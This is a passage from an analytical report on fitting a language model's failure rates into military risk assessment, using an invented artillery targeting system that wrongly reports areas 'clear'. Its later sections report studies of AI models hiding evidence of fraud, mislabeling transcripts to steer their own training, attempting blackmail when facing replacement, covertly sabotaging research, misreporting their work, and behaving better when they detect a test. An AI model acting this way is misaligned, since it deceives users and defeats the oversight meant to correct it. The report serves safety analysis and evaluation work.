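An ordinary bug is at least a fault that somebody can find. But when the fires model answers "clear" without data, that answer may result from its training rather than from a broken part or a wrong line of code.

The analyst also can't break the event down any further. NASA recommends developing a tree until it reaches events with failure data, or until it captures the dependencies between systems, whichever is more detailed. For a radio, that might mean going down to the battery and the antenna. The event "the model answers 'clear'" has only the weights below it, and nobody has failure data for individual weights.

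*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* makes the broader objection that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can largely specify in advance how a system may fail. This assumption fits language models poorly unless analysts adapt the method, because the models work in open-ended environments, their decision logic is opaque, and it may not be apparent that their output is wrong. By contrast, NASA reports that three fault trees gave a complete overview of the Minuteman missile: one for an inadvertent programmed launch, one for an accidental motor ignition and one for a launch caused by a fault. A program could probably write a similarly short list of top events for the fires officer's system, but the branches below them would be harder to complete.

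Even for a known branch, the rate may depend on context. Suppose the model's 3% is an average over two kinds of query. In routine queries, which make up 90% of those with missing data, it wrongly answers "clear" 1% of the time. In urgent ones, where the officer demands an immediate answer, it does so 21% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%. If the unit then moves to a busier front and half of these queries become urgent, the average rises to 11%, although the model is unchanged. A relay also fails more often in heat, but engineers generally know to test for that, while they may not know that the officer's wording affects a language model's failure rate.

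### Why two copies are not two checks

A contractor might offer a cheap safeguard that sends each query to two copies of the model and shows "clear" only if both agree. In the tree, the second copy becomes another input to the AND gate. If the copies' errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of the cases with missing data, and the false clearances that reach the officer would fall from three a year to one every 11 years.

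Hardware engineers call this problem common-cause failure. Suppose a radio has two cutoff circuits and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both circuits fail 0.01% of the time. But if a tenth of each circuit's failures come from a bad batch of parts that disables both, then both fail about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times as often.

Copies of a model share everything they learned, so they tend to go wrong on the same queries. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the joint rate is

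*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first part is the product an AND gate normally uses, and the second is the increase from shared errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the joint rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent, but 5% if they overlap as much as possible. The next table applies the same reasoning to two checkers that each wrongly answer "clear" in 3% of the cases with missing data.

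| How the two checkers' errors are related | Both wrongly answer "clear" | False clearances per system-year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.09% | 0.09 |
| Related only because urgent queries are harder for both | 0.45% | 0.45 |
| A correlation of 0.25 | 0.82% | 0.82 |
| The same queries mislead both | 3% | 3 |

The second row uses the rates of 1% and 21% for routine and urgent queries, and assumes that two copies choose their words independently within each kind of query. Even then, both copies are wrong five times as often as the simple product would predict. Real queries differ in much more than urgency, so the true rate would probably be higher. In the last row, the second copy adds cost and has no benefit.

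Buying the second model from another company gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and the correlation of 0.25 in the table is for the models' text answers. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

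Larger groups of models also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and found that their answers provided only about as much evidence as two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten models provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

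*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so assuming independence may be even less safe with better models. None of these studies tested missing position reports, so the fires officer's tree shouldn't use their numbers. But given their results, anyone who wants to multiply two models' error rates needs to show that the errors are independent.

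The 100 systems in the fleet also share the disposition, so the deaths may come close together. If a new type of radio sends blank reports that the model reads as "no troops", all 100 systems could start giving false clearances in the same week. The expected number of deaths is the same as if the systems failed independently, because averages add up either way.

### Entering a measured rate

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that engineers can give a language model a failure probability in the traditional way. Zhao accepts that a design fault in unchanged software recurs whenever its conditions do. The uncertainty lies with the assessor, who doesn't know which inputs trigger the fault or which inputs the system will meet. That is enough to make a probability meaningful. For simple software, it is

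probability of failure on demand = Σ *O*(*x*) *P*(*x*)

Here *x* is a kind of demand on the system, *P*(*x*) is how often it occurs in service, and *O*(*x*) is 1 if the software fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. For a model that answers partly at random, *O*(*x*) can be its failure rate on that kind of demand. The calculation for routine and urgent queries, which gives 3%, is an example.

Zhao cites an old study of IBM software to show why the weighting matters. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A program that counted the fires model's flaws without asking how often each caused a failure would learn little about the model's risk.

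On this view, the disposition can be a basic event like any other. Once testers have measured the rate, the analyst enters 0.03 in place of 1, and the expected deaths fall from 0.1 to 0.003 per system-year. The standard doesn't seem to forbid this, because paragraph 4.4 rules out historical data but not purpose-made tests, and the joint handbook allows a lower value if evidence supports it. But the 0.03 would come from the tests, and the tree would only combine it with the other figures.

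For the simple case, in which the failure proportion in the tests estimates the failure probability, Zhao lists the assumptions. In the fires officer's system, they would mean the following:

- The test queries have the same mix as those in service. A test with only routine queries would report 1%.
- Each test is an independent draw. A thousand rewordings of one query about one silent radio provide much less evidence than a thousand separate cases.
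- The configuration stays fixed, including the model version, its instructions and the data feeds, and each test starts afresh. A new model needs a new measurement.
- The judge of the answers is accurate. Somebody has to decide, for instance, whether "no units reported in the area" counts as "clear". If another language model does the grading, it may share the tested model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

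Zhao and Khlaaf disagree less than they seem to. Khlaaf doubts that anybody can quantify the novel failures of a general-purpose model, while Zhao asks for a figure only for specified users and conditions, and presents the full method as a research plan that still needs validation. A claim about a false "clear" in one system, with one known trigger condition, is about as narrow as such a claim can be. The program can therefore reasonably enter a measured rate for it in the tree if it can defend each assumption. Until then, the value stays at 1.

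## From a behavior rate to a probability level

Suppose testers have measured the fires model's behavior rate at 3%, and the rate stays the same in service. The program can't look up 3% in a table of probability levels, because those levels describe the likelihood of a mishap, and most false clearances kill nobody. The analyst first has to work out how often a false clearance ends in a death.

### The probability chain

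The expected number of mishaps is the product of five figures:

expected mishaps = exposures × trigger frequency × behavior rate × chance of being missed × chance of harm

For one system in one year, this gives

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.003

The officer misses one in ten of the three false clearances a year, which is 0.3 a year, or about one every 40 months. One in 100 missed errors kills someone, so a single system would cause a fatal strike about once in 333 years.

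Each probability has to be estimated for only the cases that remain after the earlier steps. For example, the chance of harm should be the chance that troops are in an area *for which position data are missing*. This chance could be well above the average for all strikes, because a silent radio may mean that a unit is nearby.

An error in any of the five figures changes the result by the same proportion. If the officers missed 55% of false clearances, as the very experienced radiologists did when given wrong advice, the result would rise from 0.003 to about 0.016. Measuring the behavior rate to two decimal places therefore adds little precision if the other four figures are guesses.

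### The example levels

The standard's appendix defines frequency as the actual or expected number of mishaps during a specified exposure, such as the life of one item or a given number of missile firings, flight hours, miles driven or years of service. It also gives example ranges for each probability level.

| Probability level | Example range |
|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 0.1 or more |
| Probable (B) | 0.01 to under 0.1 |
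| Occasional (C) | 0.001 to under 0.01 |
| Remote (D) | 0.000001 to under 0.001 |
| Improbable (E) | Under 0.000001 |

The Remote level covers a thousandfold range, while Probable and Occasional each cover a tenfold range. A program may use other numbers, but it must document them. The only number in the binding text is for Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million.

The appendix doesn't fix the exposure, and the fires officer's system gets a different level for almost every choice.

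| Exposure | Expected fatal mishaps | Probability level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.0000003 | Improbable (E) | Medium |
| One system for one year | 0.003 | Occasional (C) | High |
| One system for its ten-year life | 0.03 | Probable (B) | High |
| All 100 systems for ten years | 3 | Frequent (A) | High |

The last figure is above 1 because it is an expected count, not a probability. The chance of at least one fatal strike over the fleet's life is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%. When the expected count is small, it nearly equals this chance. For example, an expected count of 0.03 means a 2.96% chance of at least one fatal strike.

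### Which exposure to choose

All four rows describe the same danger, but a program that reports only the first can have the risk accepted as Medium. The program then doesn't need the concurrence of the users' representative, which a High risk would require. The per-query figure also stays the same if the Army buys 10,000 systems instead of 100, although the expected number of deaths rises a hundredfold.

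Most queries involve complete data, where this disposition poses no danger, so counting every query lowers the average risk. Even a model that answered "clear" every time data were missing would cause only 0.00001 deaths per query, which falls in the Remote level.

A shorter service life has a similar effect. If the program replaces its model every month, it could treat each version as a separate item with a one-month life. One system would then have an expected 0.00025 deaths per version, which makes the probability level Remote and the risk Serious. If every new version has the same disposition, the officers face the same danger as before, but no single entry is rated High.

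Small units are sometimes appropriate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They consider it reasonable because an airliner has many critical systems, and even a rate of one per billion hours leaves about a 10% chance that at least one of 1,000 aircraft will suffer such a failure in 30 years of service. For flight controls, they also suggest a rate per flight instead of per hour, because the danger is highest at takeoff and landing. By the same reasoning, a rate per fire mission would be more informative to an artillery commander than a rate per query.

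The standard's wording supports a longer exposure, because the binding table describes likelihood only over the life of an item or across a fleet. But the table's descriptions don't match the example numbers. At 0.03 expected deaths per system life, about one system in 33 would ever kill anyone. Most people would call that "unlikely, but possible", which is the description of Remote, but 0.03 is in the numerical range for Probable, whose description is that a mishap will occur several times in an item's life. Three deaths across the fleet fit "will occur several times", which is the fleet description of Occasional, but the number is in the range for Frequent. The risk for a single system is therefore Serious if classified by the descriptions and High if classified by the numbers.

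It is probably best to report two figures for the fires officer's system, one over the life of a single system and one over the life of the whole fleet. The first allows comparison with other equipment. From the second, the official who accepts the risk can see how many fatal strikes to expect. The fleet figure should appear as a number as well as a level, because the level Frequent covers both 0.1 deaths and 300. The appendix notes that a program should define the size of its fleet. The program should also choose the exposure before anybody knows the behavior rate, so that nobody can pick the exposure that gives the lowest risk.

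### What a clean test shows

Suppose the contractor retrains the model and testers then find no false clearances. The behavior rate may still be above zero, because there may have been too few tests to catch a false clearance.

If the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

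(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 tests without a false "clear", for example, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% or higher they would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing one. *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification* (Hegna, 2019) tabulates the chance of catching a fault for different numbers of tests. More than a third of the time, 100 tests would miss a fault with a 1% failure rate, and 1,000 tests would miss one with a 0.1% rate about as often.

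In the example, a system receives 100,000 queries in its life, and 1,000 of them lack data. The officer misses 10% of false clearances, and 1% of those missed are fatal, so on average one false clearance in 1,000 kills someone. Multiplying the 1,000 queries by this 1-in-1,000 chance gives 1, so the expected number of fatal mishaps per system life equals the behavior rate, and a bound on the rate is also a bound on that number. A rate of 3% means 0.03 expected mishaps, and a rate of 0.1% means 0.001. This equality is a coincidence of the invented figures, but it makes the required number of tests easy to work out.

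| Exposure | Clean trigger cases needed for Remote | Clean trigger cases needed for Improbable |
|---|---|---|
| One query | None | About 30 |
| One system for one year | About 300 | About 300,000 |
| One system for its life | About 3,000 | About 3 million |
| The fleet for its life | About 300,000 | About 300 million |

The unit of exposure determines how much testing the program must do. If the unit is a single query, 30 clean answers would be enough to call the mishap Improbable, but if it is the life of the fleet, the program would need 300 million.

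If the model gives one false "clear" in *n* tests, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the program would need about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000 to show that the mishap is Remote over a system's life. A bad model takes far fewer tests to rate. If the original model gave 30 false clearances in 1,000 trigger cases, its true rate would likely be between 2% and 4%. That whole range falls within the Probable level, so the program would need no further tests to assign it.

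### The limits of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why safety engineers distrust claims of very low failure rates for software. Butler and Finelli worked at NASA's Langley Research Center and were concerned with systems such as flight controls. They considered a program with a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A program that just met this requirement would fail about once every ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait about 114 years.

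Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from its improvement as testers find and fix bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

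Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the same target requires 1.14 million years of testing for a system that receives ten inputs per second, but 1.32 years for one that receives one input per day. They warn that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that someone must also check that each answer is right.

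The fires officer's system comes close to this exception. Only about two queries a week on each system involve missing data, and testers can skip the other 99%. At one second per answer, 3 million trigger cases would take 35 days on one copy of the model, or about eight hours on 100 copies. Checking the answers is harder. At 30 seconds per answer, human review would take 25,000 hours, or about a year for 12 people. Automated grading would be faster, but its error rate would have to be far below one in a million. The program would also need 3 million realistic cases that differ in more than wording.

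Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem from the other direction and ask what an observer should believe after a clean run. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. If the observer starts in a state of ignorance and sees the software run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will survive a further time *t* is

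*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half. After 3,000 clean trigger cases, the fires officers would therefore face roughly even odds of a false "clear" in the next 3,000, which the fleet meets in less than four months. This doesn't contradict a Remote rating, because most false clearances are harmless, but 3,000 clean tests fall far short of showing that the tendency is gone.

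An observer can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a stronger belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing. A good record with earlier products gives limited support for such a belief. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who started with no knowledge of its success rate should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a developer's last eight models all met the requirement, the ninth would have a 90% chance of meeting it, assuming that the nine are comparable.

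Fixing failures as they appear also has diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and it seems that only another long run without failures can rule that out. Retraining the fires model would therefore reset its count of clean cases to zero.

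One response they describe is to design the software's surroundings so that extreme reliability isn't needed. British nuclear guidelines of the time didn't let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a program applied the same floor to the behavior rate, the fires officer's system could be rated Remote over its life but never Improbable, however many tests the model passed.

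### Forecasting rare behaviors

Both papers treat a test as a single result, right or wrong. Testers can learn more from a language model, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. They can ask the same question many times and estimate how likely a bad answer is, even if the first answer was fine. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such estimates to predict failures that hadn't yet appeared in tests.

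They call the chance that a particular query produces the behavior its *elicitation probability*. Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest values, and a larger deployment will include worse queries than a small test. Their method works like this:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each query in a test set, by repeated sampling or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its words.
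2. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in service.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. The line depends on the assumption that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution.

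Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing a false "clear", and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The method predicts that it will shrink by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries, to −2.25 for the worst query in 10,000 and about −1.69 for the worst in 100,000, which is a 2% chance. The invented fleet meets about 100,000 cases of missing data in its life, so a forecast from a test of 1,000 cases would have to extend to 100 times as many.

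Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of about that length. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely several Claude models were to give harmful instructions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

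The same paper also tests behavior closer to a disposition. A model was given up to 100,000 sets of instructions, such as acting as a sales or medical assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of a bad choice was 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. The errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 when no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a program most needs a forecast.

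The probability chain uses the average rate over all trigger cases, not the rate for the worst query. The closest measure in the paper is aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of many queries produces the behavior when the model answers each once. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were typically wrong by a factor of about 20. Those forecasts were for the tiny probability of one exact sentence, so forecasts for a common answer such as "clear" might be better. But an error of that size could raise the yearly figure for one fires system from 0.003 to 0.06, moving it from Occasional to Probable.

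### Later methods and their accuracy

Other researchers have since tried to measure small probabilities directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes direct measurement from forecasting, which is better suited to predicting when rare failures will emerge at scale. It also warns that finding one failure is different from estimating how often failures occur.

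The earlier forecasts relied on one fixed sentence as a stand-in for all harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation with importance sampling. The researchers alter a model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, collect its answers, and weight each one to correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain bad answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with only 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would probably have found no bad answers.

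Their results show that a single answer per query can be very misleading. One small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of a set of harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer to each. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For another model, the most harmful of 25 paraphrases of one request raised the probability of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%. A program that tested the fires model with one phrasing of each question could therefore get the rate badly wrong. The method requires the model's weights, which a program that buys a commercial model may not have.

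*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviors using only the model's answers. The method splits a rare event into stages. If a tenth of prompts produce a fairly bad answer, a tenth of those produce a worse one, and so on for six stages, the final probability is one in a million, but testers never have to look for anything rarer than one in ten. The researchers estimated the probability of extremely long answers from 12 models, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method requires a behavior with degrees of severity. A false "clear" has no degrees, so testers would need a scale that leads up to it, such as how confidently the model describes an area without data. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and the researchers state that their results do not estimate how often a behavior occurs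 in deployment.

OpenAI compared predicted rates of misbehavior with rates in actual use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, counted 20 kinds of misbehavior, and measured the same behaviors after release. The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

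The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved the model using its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, which is much like reporting a check that nobody made. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between their test setup and the live product, which they consider fixable. An error of that size could change the risk level under the standard. If the fires model's forecast rate were 0.05% and the true rate were 21 times as high, the mishap would be Probable over a system's life instead of Remote, and the risk would be High instead of Serious. Williams and colleagues also note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

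These methods partly answer the objections from 1993. Littlewood and Strigini argued that better mathematics can't make up for a lack of evidence, but repeated sampling gets more evidence from each query. Repeated sampling helps most when the dangerous queries are like the test queries, only worse. It helps much less if the model always answers "clear" to an unusual kind of blank report that isn't in the test set.

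Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation still applies. An experiment can show that a forecasting method works only in the range where somebody can check the answer. Jones and colleagues went at most three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets, because generating the true answer for millions or billions of queries would have cost too much. A program could reasonably use a forecast to support a rating of Remote if the predicted rate is well below the threshold. To rate the mishap Improbable, it would still need millions of clean cases or a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model.

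### Risk as a compound Poisson process

The probability chain produces an average, but the official who accepts the risk may also want to know how the deaths could be spread over time. Hegna, a retired safety and reliability engineer, interprets the standard's idea of risk as a *compound Poisson process*. In a Poisson process, events happen independently at random times, at a constant average rate. In a compound one, each event also causes a loss of random size. Under this interpretation, the probability level describes the rate of mishaps, and the severity category describes the loss from each.

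The mathematics is conventional, although the standard doesn't mention Poisson processes and Hegna calls the work "experienced but non-scholarly advocacy". If mishaps occur at a rate *λ* and each causes an average loss *μ*, the expected loss over a time *t* is *λtμ*, and the chance of no mishap is e^(−*λt*).

For the invented fleet, *λ* is 0.3 fatal strikes a year. Over ten years, there is a 5% chance of no fatal strikes and an 18% chance of five or more. If each strike killed four soldiers on average, the expected number of deaths would be 12 instead of 3. The risk matrix would give the same result, because any death is Catastrophic.

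Hegna's main complaint is that the standard measures hardware and software risks in ways that can't be compared. Hegna proposes converting software tests into an equivalent period of error-free operation. One fires system encounters 100 cases of missing data a year, so 3,000 such test cases without an error would count as 30 years of operation. The program could then compare that result with the record of a radio or a gun.

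The conversion requires independent test cases. If the 3,000 cases were rewordings of only 100 situations, and the model responded the same way to every rewording of a situation, the upper bound on the behavior rate would rise from 0.1% to 3%.

Mishaps in service may not be independent either, since all 100 systems share the disposition. If fatal strikes came in clusters of ten, the expected number over the fleet's life would still be three, but there would be a 74% chance of none and a 26% chance of at least ten. The program office would presumably shut the system down after the first few deaths, which would reduce the total if they were far enough apart for anyone to react.

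Clustering also makes a good early record less informative. If mishaps were independent, the fleet would have a 41% chance of having no fatal strike in its first three years. If they came in clusters of ten, the chance would be 91%, so the program office could infer very little about the danger from three years without a fatal strike.

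## Whether a rate measured in tests holds in service

Every figure so far for the fires officer's system depends on the assumption that the model answers "clear" without data as often in service as in tests. An engineer can enter a battery pack's weight in a hazard record once, because the pack weighs the same on a test bench as on a soldier's chest. A behavior rate is less dependable, because it depends on the recorded trigger condition and may also depend on details that nobody thought to record, such as the phrasing of a question or signs that the situation is a test.

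Researchers measure these rates with *propensity evaluations*. They typically put a model in the same invented situation many times, and a person or another model classifies each run by what the tested model did.

### Some measured rates

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six companies and provides some of the most detailed recent figures on false reporting. In one scenario, the model works as an agent on the laptop of a startup founder who is closing the company and has moved $35,000 of its money to a personal account. The founder asks for help with the paperwork. Each model was run 20 times. DeepSeek V4 changed the company's records in ways that could hide evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

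The same researchers gave models transcripts in which an AI system had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the system had complied. The correct answer was always no, but the prompt also said that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models not to behave that way. Claude Mythos Preview wrongly answered "compliant" in 85.6% of 90 calls, and in at least one of those wrong answers it had already reached the correct answer in its written reasoning. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11.1% of calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. The researchers had chosen kinds of refusals that Claude models often treat as morally important, so the gap doesn't show that the other companies' models are more honest in general.

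*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a more ordinary situation, an edge case in which following the rules was awkward. Gemini 3 broke the rules in 80% of runs and concealed this from the user. The other models broke them in 65% to 100% of runs.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured *covert actions*, such as withholding or distorting information that a user needs. They found that OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases, and that training it on rules against deception reduced this to 0.4%.

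In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

The rates range from zero to 100% and differ widely between models on the same task, so a program can't use another model's rate for the fires model. The program also needs far more than 20 runs to measure a rate as low as 3%.

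### Wording and test settings

Lynch and colleagues kept the transcripts the same and changed only the sentence about training. When they wrote that developers would train models against the behavior in "compliant" transcripts instead, the error rate fell from 85.6% to 16.7% for Mythos Preview and from 74.4% to 3.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. With no sentence about training, Mythos Preview's rate was 27.8%.

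A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7% of calls, even with the original sentence about training. But the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to choose. Six of the 22 labels it did give (27%) were wrong. Similarly, if new instructions made the fires model decline most questions, its false clearances per query would fall, but the answers it did give might be no more reliable.

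A limit on how much text a model can produce can change its measured error rate. The researchers first measured a rate of 50.0% for Opus 4.8, but some calls hit the limit before the model reached a label. With a higher limit, the rate was 74.4%. A hazard record should therefore include the test settings as well as the model's name.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) found similar sensitivity in *Propensity Inference*, where they varied 12 features of the setting across 23 models and 11 environments. Six were strategic, meaning roughly that they would matter to a model pursuing a goal, and six were not. The two groups explained about equal amounts of the models' unsanctioned behavior. An analyst who varied only the strategic features would therefore miss about half of what the 12 features explain.

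Järviniemi and colleagues also found some evidence that newer models are becoming more sensitive to conflicts between goals. The fires model faces such a conflict whenever an officer demands an immediate answer and the data are missing. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive under a deadline. Testers should therefore measure the rate for urgent queries separately from the rate for routine ones.

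A program can remove some of the variation through the system's design. If officers choose an area on a map and press a button, the model always receives the same question, and testers don't have to guess how a tired officer might phrase it.

### Scenarios built to provoke the behavior

Lynch and colleagues looked for failures by inventing scenarios, running them, and adjusting them until something interesting happened. They warn that this affects comparisons between models, because they developed the scenarios using only a few of the models. A model with a low failure rate may be safer, or the researchers may not have found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

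Anthropic's earlier *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) has the same limitation. In its best-known scenario, a model learns that a company is about to replace it and receives compromising information about the executive responsible. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. In the probability chain, that is a very high behavior rate under a trigger condition that may almost never occur. Without an estimate of how often the condition occurs, an analyst can't convert the 96% into a number of mishaps.

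Scenarios like these are better for finding hazards than for rating them. If the fires model invents an answer in a contrived test, the program has good reason to open an entry in the hazard log, but it should leave the probability level blank until it has tested the model with ordinary gaps in the data.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a benchmark covering 37 behaviors, leaves to future work whether models that do badly in tests also do badly in use. It suggests comparing scores with incident reports and user complaints. Improvement on a known test is also hard to interpret. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios, and its newer models may be better behaved generally. But Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks.

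A program could protect itself by keeping its own test cases secret from the developer and replacing them regularly.

### Models that recognize a test

A language model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so a rate measured in tests can be a poor guide to its behavior in service. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether the situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that o3 and similar models take fewer covert actions when they are more aware of being in a test. Some of the improvement from 13% to 0.4% may therefore be due to better recognition of tests.

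The runs in the blackmail scenario could have differed in other ways, since the model reached its own conclusion. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It adds one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, stating that the task is part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
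|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line barely affected the older model but cut the newer model's rate almost fivefold. This result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, if the fires model behaved like Fable 5.2 and its tests were easy to recognize, a rate of 3% in tests could mean about 15% in service.

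Fable 5.2 also took shortcuts in very few of peralice's other tests. The few cases the grader flagged looked at first like grader errors, but closer inspection showed that the model had reported using different numbers from those in its code. If a model misreports its work and the person checking the results believes it, the measured rate can be too low.

Anthropic's figures suggest that models are recognizing tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model internally treated an audit as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior.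 An analyst can't correct a measured rate for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave better. In an experiment where Gemini 3.1 Pro often secretly undermined research it had objected to, Lynch and colleagues found covert sabotage in seven of the 12 runs in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and in four of the other eight. A model's mistaken belief that it is in a test can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration error, the models did have access, and they broke into real systems.

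Military units train with the same equipment they take to war, so the fires model might receive invented unit names and tidy coordinates in exercises and messier queries in combat. It could also misclassify a real mission as an exercise. A program could test for both problems by running queries that differ only in such details.

### Changes between versions

Lynch and colleagues tested four successive versions of Claude Opus in two scenarios. One involved the founder's paperwork. In the other, the model was a research agent that had objected to an experiment. Some versions blocked or altered the experiment without permission but told the team what they had done.

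| Version | Changed records to hide evidence | Openly interfered with the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
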